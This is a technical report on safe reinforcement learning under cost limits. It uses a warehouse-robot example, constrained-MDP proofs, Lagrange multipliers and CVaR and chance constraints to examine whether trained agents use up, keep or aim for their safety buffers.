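# Whether safe reinforcement learning agents spend, keep or aim for their safety buffers

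## Cost limits, safety buffers and three ways an agent can use them

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment assigns to unsafe behaviour, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. The people who set the limit often do not trust it to be exact, because they may have misjudged the danger or may expect the agent to behave a little worse in use than in training. They therefore ask for a lower cost, or more distance from hazards, than they strictly need, and this deliberate gap is called a safety buffer. A trained agent may use up the buffer, leave it alone, or steer towards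 the limit as a target.

For example, a delivery robot might work in a warehouse with an oily patch of floor. One episode is a shift of 1,000 time steps. The robot earns reward for each parcel it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends on the oil. A shortcut across the patch takes five steps on oil and saves time on ten trips per shift. With no cost limit, the robot earns the most reward by taking the shortcut on all ten trips, which incurs a total cost of 50.

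The robot's policy, written π, is its rule for acting: for each state of the world, a probability for each possible action. Its return is the reward summed over an episode. Write R(π) for the return that a policy earns on average, and C(π) for the cost it incurs on average. With a cost limit d, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward, a cost and a cost limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many authors discount later rewards and costs so that they count for less.

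Suppose the cost limit d is 25, so the robot can take five shortcuts a shift without exceeding it. If it takes three, its realised cost is 15 and it leaves slack of 10. The limit is an active constraint because more shortcuts would mean more parcels. A limit of 60 would not be active, since the robot runs out of useful shortcuts at a cost of 50. Because d applies to an average, a robot that has a cost of 50 on half its shifts and zero on the rest also complies.

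The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, illustrates the appeal of this set-up with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. The procedure does not require the car to have fewer collisions than that.

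### The assumption behind a limit

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the technical paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to express safety requirements. They preferred it to multi-objective methods, which trade several goals off against each other, because they argued that there is generally a saturation point past which lowering the cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". In the constrained approach, the cost limit marks that point.

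Under this assumption, a policy with a cost of 2 and a policy with a cost of 24 rank equally if they earn the same return. If the second delivers one more parcel, it ranks higher. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also observed that a policy with large slack and a policy at the boundary satisfy the same feasibility inequality. They proved that when no reward-maximising policy stays within the limit, every optimal policy has a cost equal to the limit.

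Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the cost measures. It seems fine for the load on a beam whose breaking point engineers know well, but it is much harder to accept for a count of collisions, where twenty are worse than ten whatever the limit. Ray and colleagues did not apply the assumption consistently. When they ranked agents that all met the limit, they gave credit for a lower cost rate (total cost over training divided by the number of steps) because fewer unsafe things had happened. Later scoring has more strictly ignored differences below the limit. In the results tables of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a successor benchmark, Ji, Zhang and colleagues noted that lower costs are better only "when beyond the threshold".

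A user who wants a buffer at least partly disagrees with the assumption. They either think that cost below d still matters, or doubt that d is set correctly or that the agent will stay within it. The CMDP has no term for any of these worries, so the user has to account for them in d, the cost or some other component.

### The Safety Gymnasium tasks

Researchers mostly study these questions on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium, which has two families of tasks. Recent papers still regularly use both families, including *SB-TRPO* (2025), a study of hard safety constraints, and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026).

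In the navigation tasks, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press the right button, push a box or run around a circle. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive on a flat plane, to the four-legged Doggo. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation page describes the Goal task, in which the robot gains reward for moving towards the goal, loses reward for moving away, and earns a bonus on arrival. A new goal then appears. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The easier constrained level has eight hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The harder level has ten hazards, plus ten fragile vases that the robot must not hit. Other tasks assign a cost to touching pillars, pressing a wrong button or crossing a boundary wall.

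The velocity tasks use walking, hopping and swimming robots that earn more reward the faster they go. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed threshold and 0 otherwise. The developers set the threshold at half the top speed a robot reached after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety constraint. The threshold is therefore a convention and does not mark a physically dangerous speed. For the one-legged Hopper, the threshold rose from 0.37 in the first version of the tasks to 0.74 in the next.

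Cost in both families counts unsafe steps. A default setting described under Safety-Gymnasium's *base task* makes every cost 1 or 0, so a robot that clips the edge of a hazard for one step incurs the same cost as one that sits in the middle for one step. Without this setting, the hazard formula in Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation would give a higher cost at the centre of a circle than at its rim. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 with 1,000-step episodes, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps, and 25 has remained a common choice.

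The cost limit strongly constrains agents in these tasks. Ji and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO incurred a cost of about 48 with the Point robot on the easier Goal level, and close to or above 900 on four of the six single-robot velocity tasks. A constrained version of PPO cut cost on the velocity tasks by 98% and reward by 45%.

### Where a buffer can sit

The simplest way to add a buffer is to lower the cost limit used in training. The user accepts a cost of up to d but gives the training algorithm an inner limit of d − m, where m is the size of the buffer. For the warehouse robot, a buffer of 5 lowers the limit from 25 to 20, so the robot can take four shortcuts instead of five.

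A user can also keep the cost limit unchanged and widen the zone that incurs cost, for example by starting it 20 centimetres outside the oil. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page explains that users can do this directly by changing an object's size and cost formula. A small grid world called *Island Navigation* offers a simpler example. It labels the agent's square "water" if the agent is in the water and "danger" if the water is one square away, but by default only "water" incurs cost. Adding a cost for "danger" would create a buffer one square wide.

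Widening the zone has a less obvious effect than lowering the limit. If each shortcut now takes seven counted steps, five of them on oil, a limit of 25 allows between three and four shortcuts on average, and the time on the oil itself drops to about 18 steps. But steps on the rim and steps on the oil count equally toward the limit, so the limit gives the robot no reason to prefer the rim. If the robot found some use for standing in the oil, it could spend all 25 steps there.

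The third place is a shield, a component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Here the buffer is a stricter threshold. For example, the shield steps in 30 centimetres from the oil when 10 would be enough. Industrial robots have a similar buffer. In *Setting safety speed*, a thread on a user forum for Universal Robots' machines, one owner asks why a robot with a set limit of 350 mm/s moves at only 200. The controller always subtracts 150 mm/s as an extra safety margin. The owner needs 250 mm/s, would have to enter 400 to get it, and asks how to reduce the deduction. This is only an anecdote and involves no learning agent, but it shows that people spend buffers too.

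All of these differ from a buffer that the user merely hopes for. A user who trains with d = 25 and trusts that the robot will stay around 20 has not built a buffer into the problem. Any slack that appears is a by-product of the training method and may disappear with a better optimiser or a longer run. If the user trains with d = 20 instead, a robot that uses its full allowance still ends 5 below the true limit. This assumes that training meets its limit, which it often does not. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained the Point robot on the easier Goal level with a limit of 25, using two common rules for adjusting the penalty on cost. Over ten runs each, the average cost was 25.5 with one rule and 30.8 with the other. Given that spread, they asked whether practitioners should train at stricter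 limits than they need.

### Spenders, keepers and aimers

This report distinguishes three patterns of behaviour, in which an agent spends, keeps or aims for its safety buffer. These terms describe whether and how realised cost changes when someone changes the limit or the reward, not the agent's motives.

A *spender* uses the slack below its cost limit only when doing so increases its reward. A *keeper* stays well below the limit even when it could earn more reward by going closer. An *aimer* moves towards the limit even when the extra cost brings no extra reward.

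At a single limit these are easy to confuse. If the warehouse robot has a limit of 25 and settles at 25, it could be a spender or an aimer, because every unit up to 25 buys deliveries. The test that separates them is to raise the limit into a range where extra cost brings no extra reward. For the warehouse robot that means anything above 50:

| | Limit goes from 25 to 40 (more shortcuts still pay) | Limit goes from 60 to 100 (no useful shortcuts left) |
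|---|---|---|
| Spender | Cost rises from about 25 to about 40 | Cost stays at about 50 |
| Keeper | Cost stays clearly below the limit, and the robot forgoes deliveries | Cost stays at or below 50 |
| Aimer | Cost rises from about 25 to about 40 | Cost rises from about 60 to about 100 |

An aimer in the right-hand column would have to stay on the oil for no benefit. That column does little to distinguish a spender from a keeper, since both leave slack there. Telling them apart requires the left-hand column, where using the slack brings a benefit.

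Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, introduced a useful term for the difference between the columns. They call a problem "tempting" if some policy earns more than the best policy the limit allows; any such policy must break the limit. They also pointed out that moving the limit can make a problem tempting or non-tempting. They set the non-tempting problems aside because ordinary reinforcement learning already solves them. That made sense for a study of attacks on safe agents, but the non-tempting problems are the ones that would reveal an aimer.

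Real tasks are less clear-cut than the warehouse. Spoor and colleagues traced the best return they could get at each cost level on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks by training with 25 different fixed penalty weights on cost. With the Point robot on the Circle task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and only slightly after that. For Hopper, it rises steeply up to about 25, more slowly until about 300, then steeply again. A tester can therefore find ranges where extra cost brings almost no extra reward, but it usually brings a little, so a limit above the unconstrained agent's cost is the safer choice.

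Their Hopper results show why this matters. With one standard rule for adjusting the penalty, increasing the limit from 25 to 400 raised the average cost from 24.5 to 357.8, while the average return stayed at about 1,683. An aimer would produce these figures, but so would a spender that tried for extra reward and failed to get it. The second explanation is possible because the curve rises over that range. Runs with a fixed penalty also averaged a return of about 1,980 at a cost of 429, though with a very wide spread.

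Some agents are aimers by design. In the method of Fan and colleagues, each reward-improving step includes a correction proportional to the gap between the current cost and the limit. The correction lowers cost when it is above the limit and raises it when it is below. Fan and colleagues showed that using up slack in this way improves reward when the directions that increase reward and cost are positively aligned, but the correction in their basic update does not depend on that alignment.

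An agent can also look like a keeper without being one. On the harder Goal level with the four-legged Doggo, seven of the eight constrained algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested finished with a cost of zero, but their returns were below 0.1, compared with 42 for unconstrained PPO. These robots had hardly learned the task, so their low cost doesn't show that they gave up available reward. A spender can look like a keeper if its developers trained it with the limit d − m and an outside evaluator compares its cost with d. The developers created that gap of m, so the evaluator needs to know which limit they used in training before interpreting it.

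## Why the best policy under an average-cost limit usually uses all of it

In theory, an agent that solves its CMDP perfectly is a spender. If exceeding the limit would earn more reward, the best policy within the limit has an average cost of exactly d. The proof mixes two policies, so the simplest first example is a robot that has only two.

### Two policies and a coin

Suppose a robot has a cautious policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 5, and a fast policy with a return of 20 and a cost of 45. At the start of each episode it picks the fast policy with probability p and otherwise picks the cautious one. On average:

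return = 10 + 10p

cost = 5 + 40p

With a cost limit of 25, the robot can run fast half the time (p = 0.5), for a return of 15. A smaller p also meets the limit but gives a lower return. At p = 0.4, for example, the cost is 21 and the return is 14.

Now the user adds a buffer of 5 and trains with an inner limit of 20. The best p drops to 0.375 and the return to 13.75. The robot again uses the whole limit it trained with, and the buffer between 20 and 25 stays unused because the training problem doesn't include the limit of 25. If the user trained with 25, p = 0.375 would give a lower return than the best p.

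The buffer lowers the return by 1.25 and reduces the share of fast episodes from four in eight to three in eight, but each fast episode still has a cost of 45. The buffer can be at most 20, because a larger one would push the inner limit below 5, which neither policy can meet.

### The proof

Fan and colleagues proved the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. They assumed that at least one policy meets the limit and that every policy with the highest possible reward breaks it. Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which is a table of how much time the agent spends taking each action a in each state s:

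ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The entries of the table add up to 1. The return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state and action, divided by 1 − γ. The same sum with costs in place of rewards gives C(π).

The table is useful because return and cost are both weighted sums of its entries, so averaging two tables also averages their returns and costs. Return and cost depend on the policy itself in a more complicated way, because changing one action changes which states the agent reaches later.

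The average of two tables is always the table of some policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, explains how to recover that policy by dividing the entry for each action in a state by the total for that state. Suppose the cautious policy spends 2% of its time at a junction and always turns left there, while the fast policy spends 6% of its time there and always turns right. An equal mix has 1% for left and 3% for right, so the new policy turns right with probability 0.75. It doesn't need a coin flip at the start of the episode to choose between the cautious and fast policies.

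The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit, π*, leaves slack, so that C(π*) < d. Let π_r be a policy that maximises reward with no limit. By assumption C(π_r) > d. It must also earn strictly more than π*, because otherwise π* would be a reward maximiser that meets the limit, and the assumption rules that out. Now mix the two tables, with weight p on π_r:

return = (1 − p) R(π*) + p R(π_r), which exceeds R(π*) for every p above 0

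cost = (1 − p) C(π*) + p C(π_r), which is at most d as long as p ≤ (d − C(π*)) / (C(π_r) − C(π*))

The last fraction is positive because π* has slack. So some policy meets the limit and gets more reward than π*, which contradicts π* being the best policy. Therefore C(π*) = d. For the cautious and fast policies with a limit of 25, the fraction is (25 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.5, which matches the earlier coin flip.

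The paper presents this as a well-known property of CMDPs. Four years earlier, Liu and colleagues had proved a closely related result using a random draw instead of tables. Their result applies to "tempting" problems, in which some policy earns more than π*, the best policy within the limit. They enlarge the set of policies by adding an input that is randomly set to 0 or 1 at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The agent follows the higher-earning policy on a 1 and π* on a 0. If the average cost of π* were below the limit, the right probability of drawing a 1 would bring the average cost up to the limit and raise the return. This gives their Lemma 2, which states that the best policy in the enlarged set for a tempting problem has a cost exactly equal to the limit.

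The coin works for anything averaged over episodes, discounted or not, so this version also covers the undiscounted cost totals in Safety Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues add that the enlargement is not always necessary, because in most environments the achievable pairs of return and cost form a connected set. That argument looks incomplete, because connectedness guarantees that some policy has a cost equal to the limit, but not that this policy is the best one. In finite discounted problems, the enlargement is unnecessary because the policy recovered from the tables achieves the same averages without the extra input.

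### What a unit of buffer costs

The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a price in reward for each unit of cost. With this price, a policy's score is:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

For any price of zero or more, the highest score over all policies is at least R(π*), because π* stays within the limit and any slack can only raise its score. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the highest score equals R(π*) at some price λ* if rewards are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Return is not a concave function of the policy, so this result isn't obvious. Their proof uses the same mixing of occupancy measures.

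A short argument in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* then connects the price to slack. In the notation used here:

R(π*) = highest score at λ* ≥ L(π*, λ*) = R(π*) + λ* (d − C(π*)) ≥ R(π*)

The first and last expressions are equal, so every step between them must be an equality, and λ* (d − C(π*)) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that at the optimum either the policy has no slack or the multiplier λ* is zero.

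In the two-policy example, 40 more units of cost bring 10 more units of return, so each unit of cost adds 0.25 units of return. A buffer of 5 therefore reduces return by 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, as before. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the 0.25 a "shadow price", the economists' term for the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to resources other than safety. Its software agent searches a database under several budgets, and the multiplier on tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) is the accuracy gained from one more token.

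Knowing the right penalty is not enough to find the right policy. At a penalty of 0.25, the cautious policy scores 10 − 1.25 = 8.75 and the fast one 20 − 11.25 = 8.75 (leaving out the constant λd), so every mix of the two gets the same score. The robot should always run fast at 0.2 and never at 0.3, so no fixed penalty singles out the half-and-half mix. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that such ties arise whenever the best policy has to randomise. An agent trained with a fixed penalty of exactly λ* can therefore end up well inside the limit or well over it.

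The price at the limit can also understate the cost of a large buffer. Write R*(d) for the best return available under a limit d. Boyd and Vandenberghe give an inequality that, for a buffer of size m, becomes:

R*(d − m) ≤ R*(d) − λ* m

So a buffer of m lowers the best return by at least m times the price. In the example, the loss is exactly m times the price because the best return rises in a straight line between costs of 5 and 45. Suppose the robot also has a medium policy with a return of 16 and a cost of 20. With a limit of 25, it now mixes medium and fast, for a return of 16.8 at a price of 0.16. A buffer of 5 lowers the return by 0.8, which is 5 times the price. A buffer of 10 lowers it by 2.8, more than 10 times the price (1.6), because below a cost of 20 the robot has to mix in the cautious policy, and each unit of cost it gives up there lowers the return by 0.4.

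Paternain and colleagues proved that R* is always a concave function of the cost limit, so each further unit of buffer reduces the best achievable return by at least as much as the one before. On the Circle task with the Point robot, return flattens above a cost of about 20, so with a limit of 25, a buffer of 5 should reduce return only slightly, but a buffer of 15 should reduce it considerably.

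This reading of the multiplier requires the probabilities of moving between states to be fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are uncertain and the designer wants a policy that works in the worst case. Even the best multiplier then leaves a gap between the highest score and the best return, and removing the uncertainty closes the gap. A user who plans for the worst case in this way can't rely on the multiplier to measure the buffer's value.

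### When the reward maximiser is harmless

With a limit of 60, the fast policy complies with 15 to spare, because its average cost is 45. No policy earns more reward, so raising the limit further would not help. As the limit rises, a perfect optimiser's average cost therefore rises with it up to 45 and then stays there.

However, when the price is zero, nothing discourages pointless cost. Suppose the warehouse robot has a limit of 60, takes its ten useful shortcuts at a cost of 50, and then idles on the oil for ten more steps without missing a delivery. Its return is unchanged, but its cost rises to 60. Under the CMDP, this policy ties with one that idles on clean floor instead. An aimer in this range can therefore be optimal, and the training algorithm determines which of the tied policies the agent learns.

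### Policies that cannot randomise

If the robot can't flip a coin to choose between policies, the best policy may leave much of the limit unused. With a limit of 25, the robot has to run the cautious policy every time, which leaves 20 units unused. Raising the limit to 40 changes nothing, but at 45 the robot can run the fast policy, and the return jumps from 10 to 20. Below 45, the robot appears to be keeping a buffer, although it would use the slack if it could. At the original limit of 25, requiring a buffer of up to 20 wouldn't reduce the return.

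*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with the same structure in a single decision. An agent starts in the left state with probability β and otherwise in the right state. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but lowers the safety score by 1. Staying on the left changes neither, and staying on the right adds 1 to both. The average safety score must be at least zero, and only the first step matters. With β = 0.8, the best policy stays with probability 0.75 when it starts on the left, which gives an average reward of 0.4 and an average safety score of exactly zero. The best policy without randomness always stays and earns 0.2 on average. If β rises to 0.9, the randomised policy breaks the limit with an average safety score of −0.125, while the policy that always stays still complies.

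There are good reasons to want policies without randomness. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and according to the blog post, a company would struggle to justify random decisions. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

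The problem is smaller than it looks, partly because very little randomness is necessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages, that an agent with K limits never needs to randomise in more than K states. With a single limit, a fixed rotation works just as well as randomising. The example robot could have an average cost of exactly 20 without flipping a coin if it kept count and ran fast in three out of every eight episodes.

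The other is that the environment often supplies the randomness. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, studied problems in which no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In these problems, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same return and costs. Roughly, the robot can use the last digits of its own position instead of flipping a coin. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, consider the condition mild because physical systems are usually noisy. That seems right, but the theorem only guarantees that a suitable policy exists. A neural network that responds smoothly to position may never learn to act so differently at two neighbouring points.

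### Policies that training does not find

The proof compares π* with every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Fan and colleagues extend the result to a restricted set of policies only if that set contains one as good as the best overall. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the resulting occupancy measure is off by at most ε / (1 − γ). This bound is not very tight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it equals 1, which is half the maximum possible difference of 2 between two occupancy measures.

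Training may not reach the best policy even if the network can represent it. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, and a policy with plenty of slack may have no small step that raises its reward. Fan and colleagues worked out the local value of slack. Let g_r and g_c be the directions in which small changes to the network raise reward and cost fastest. Moving along g_c raises reward by about ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² per unit of cost, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. This ratio is a local version of the price. If it is zero or negative, using a little slack this way doesn't raise reward, even when a very different policy would get much more.

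There is some evidence that leaving part of the limit unused loses reward in practice. With the Point robot on the easier Goal level, they found that two existing algorithms, CRPO and ESPO, settled well inside the limit and earned less reward than a method that went up to it, though this is only one task. The Hopper curve of Spoor and colleagues also looks suspicious, because it steepens again after a flat stretch, and the true best-return curve can never steepen. Choosing at random between policies on either side of the flat stretch would beat the ones in the middle. Some of this may be noise, but any real steepening means that training failed to find better policies.

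### Hard limits

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a stricter rule than a limit on average cost. Under their rule, the running total of cost must stay within a budget at every moment of every episode. They proved that randomness doesn't help here, because for any randomised policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much and never has a higher running total. With a hard limit of 25 per episode, the example robot can never run fast, so its best policy again leaves 20 units unused.

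An average limit is a poor substitute for a hard one. With an inner limit of 20, three in eight episodes still have a cost of 45. To rule out those episodes, the user would have to lower the average limit to 5.

Under a hard limit, the reward lost to a buffer also no longer grows smoothly with the buffer's size. McMahan and Zhu showed that the problem contains the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag that holds a fixed weight. For the warehouse robot, the items are shortcuts that each use 5 units of the budget. A budget of 25 fits five shortcuts. A budget of 24 fits four with 4 units left over, and a budget of 20 fits the same four exactly. A buffer of 1 therefore loses as much reward as a buffer of 5, so a user who wants any buffer may as well take the larger one.

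The strictest rule allows no cost in any state. If costs are never negative, an average limit of zero is equivalent, and every policy that complies has a cost of exactly zero. The boundary result is then trivially true, but the user can't create a buffer by lowering the limit. They have to require distance from the hazard instead, for example by widening the zone that incurs cost. If the shortest route runs along the edge of the oil, the best policy follows that edge, and after the user widens the zone by 20 centimetres, it follows the zone's new edge.

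## Deciding what the buffer limits: average cost, single episodes or distance from danger

A buffer on the average cost does not necessarily limit the cost of any single episode. For the robot that switches between a cautious and a fast policy, tightening the limit from 25 to 20 cut the share of fast episodes from 50% to 37.5%, but each fast episode still had a cost of 45.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example of a policy whose average cost is below the limit but which exceeds the limit in most episodes. An episode has two steps. At each step the agent can move, for a reward and a cost of 1 each, or do nothing. The limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2. The example is a little unfair, since an overshoot of 0.05 hardly matters.

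Their experiment is more worrying, because a limit on average cost lowered the average by a third but the worst episodes became more than twice as bad. They trained the Point robot to reach a goal near a single hazard, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adjustable penalty on cost and a limit of 15 on average cost. Over 300 test episodes the average cost was 14.3, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8, so the rest must have averaged about 0.1. Without the limit, the same algorithm had a higher average cost, 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged only 56.5. With three training runs per algorithm, one bad run could account for this result.

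According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), lopsided costs like these are common because one violation tends to lead to more. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is probably still next to it and could hit it again.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Write Z for the cost of a single episode, so that C(π) is the average of Z. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of Z over the worst fraction α of episodes. If q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes stays at or below, then:

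CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

The policy must keep CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d. At α = 1 this is the ordinary limit on the average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches a hard limit on the worst episode. Conventions for α differ, sometimes within one paper. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over the worst α in one formula and over the worst 1 − α in another, so a setting of 0.1 copied from a paper could mean either the worst tenth or the worst nine tenths.

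Suppose the two-policy robot has to keep the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes at or below 25. If it runs fast in a fraction p of episodes, with p below 0.1, the worst tenth contains all the fast episodes and some cautious ones, and its average cost is 5 + 400p. The best p is 0.05, which gives a return of 10.5. A buffer of 5 lowers the limit to 20 and the best p to 0.0375.

The robot uses the whole limit in both cases. The earlier proof by mixing policies still works, because it only requires that adding a little of a higher-reward policy raises the limited quantity a little. CVaR has this property when costs are bounded. So if some policy outside the limit earns more reward, and the agent can choose between policies at random at the start of each episode, the best mixture has a CVaR of exactly d. Its average cost can be far lower. Here the average is 7, and an evaluator who compared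 it with the limit of 25 would wrongly conclude that the robot keeps its buffer.

To train under such a limit, Yang and colleagues' algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation of the cost and assumes a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For α = 0.1, the limit then becomes:

mean cost ≤ d − 1.75 × standard deviation

This method limits the average cost and sets the buffer in proportion to the standard deviation. With a limit of d = 15 and a standard deviation of 4, the buffer is 7, so the mean cost can be at most 8. If the agent halves the standard deviation, the buffer shrinks to 3.5 and the mean can rise to 11.5.

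The test results on the single-hazard task, all with a limit of 15 where there was one, were:

| What the limit applied to | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Average | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| Worst 90% of episodes | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| Worst 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Worst 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The agent with a limit on its worst tenth came close to that limit. The two agents with milder settings did not. Cost averaged 4.6 over the worst 90% for one and 3.6 over the worst half for the other. The 90% agent had a higher return than the agent with a limit on its average cost, with less than a third as much cost. So the agent with the average limit settled close to it without getting the best return available within it.

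A follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), suggests that some of the slack under CVaR limits comes from estimation error. It used a toy game in which spies choose how much risk to take on each mission. Riskier missions bring more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. When each spy went on 100 missions, total cost was roughly bell-shaped and the agents met the limit at every α. They came close to it at mild settings and stayed further below it at strict ones. Returns were higher when agents used more of the limit, so they were giving up reward by staying below it.

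In a second version, spies who learned too little in their first five missions retired early, which gave the distribution of costs two peaks. The bell-shaped estimate was then too low in the tail, which made the automatic buffer too small, and the agent broke its limit at strict settings. An agent that learned the shape of the distribution stayed within the limit throughout.

### Limiting how often an episode goes over

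Some methods limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a chosen value. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) lists these "chance constraints" as the main alternative to CVaR for controlling bad cases. The rule is:

Pr(Z > d) ≤ δ

An equivalent rule is that the cost which a fraction 1 − δ of episodes stays within, called a quantile, must be at most d. With δ = 0.1, the two-policy robot runs fast in exactly a tenth of its episodes. This is again a boundary to ride, but now a user who lowers d from 25 to 20 gets nothing for it, because a fast episode exceeds both. The buffer has to go into δ instead. The best policies under each rule compare as follows:

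| Rule | Fast episodes with d = 25 | Fast episodes with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most d | 50% | 37.5% |
| Worst tenth averages at most d | 5% | 3.75% |
| At most a tenth of episodes exceed d | 10% | 10% |
| No episode exceeds d | 0% | 0% |

A probability limit also doesn't account for the size of an overshoot. The warehouse robot's shortcuts cost 5 each and stop being useful after ten. With d = 25 and δ = 0.1, its best plan is to take five shortcuts on nine shifts out of ten and all ten shortcuts on the tenth. This uses up both allowances, since ordinary shifts end at exactly 25 and exactly a tenth of shifts go over. The average cost is 27.5, which an average limit of 25 would forbid. Once a shift has gone over, more time on the oil has no effect on whether the robot meets the probability limit. CVaR avoids this problem because it includes the size of the overshoot. It is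 also stricter, because if the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, no more than a tenth can exceed 25.

A user can also reach a chosen probability δ of exceeding d by tuning an ordinary limit. The user trains with an inner limit of d − m, where m is a gap that process engineers call a backoff, then simulates many episodes, counts how many exceed d, and adjusts m until the share falls to δ. For the two-policy robot, the share that exceeds 25 is (20 − m)/40, so a target of 10% requires a backoff of 16 and an inner limit of 9. Engineers can do the same for a quantity that has to stay in range at every moment, such as a reactor's temperature. If the original requirement is g(x_t) ≤ 0 for the state x_t at time t, the tightened one is g(x_t) + b_t ≤ 0, with a larger backoff b_t at times when the state is harder to predict.

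The agent then uses up the inner limit, and the user, who wants the smallest backoff that works, chooses one that puts the probability of exceeding the limit at the maximum allowed. This leaves little room for error in estimating that probability. If 10 of 100 simulated episodes exceed the limit, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

The margin can also be built into the cost function. Li and colleagues learn this function from people's judgements of which episodes are safe. Ordinary training pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above zero, but theirs pushes it above a higher number, which they call a dead zone. Suppose safe episodes have a cost of −1 and unsafe ones a cost of +1. An average limit of zero then allows half the episodes to be unsafe. If the dead zone raises the cost of unsafe episodes to +3, the same limit allows only a quarter to be unsafe. The agent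 can still use the whole limit, but each unsafe episode uses more of it.

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) describes one framework that accepts limits on the mean, CVaR or variance, or on the probability of reaching bad states, so a user doesn't necessarily need a different algorithm for each rule. Variance seems a poor choice on its own, because a robot that incurs a cost of 45 every time has zero variance.

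### Limits at every step

All the rules so far add up cost over an episode, so an agent can do something dangerous at one step and make up for it at others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead require safety in every state the agent visits:

h(x_t) ≤ 0 for every step t

For the warehouse robot, h could be 0.3 minus its distance from the oil in metres, which would keep it at least 30 centimetres away. The boundary is now a line on the floor, and the best policy may move the robot right along it, so any buffer has to be included in h.

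The Lagrangian approach needs one multiplier per state when each state has its own rule. A single multiplier for the sum of all violations tends to make the agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a neural network that takes a state and outputs a penalty for it. Such networks are hard to train because the penalty lags behind the policy and then overshoots, and the error spreads to neighbouring states as the network generalises.

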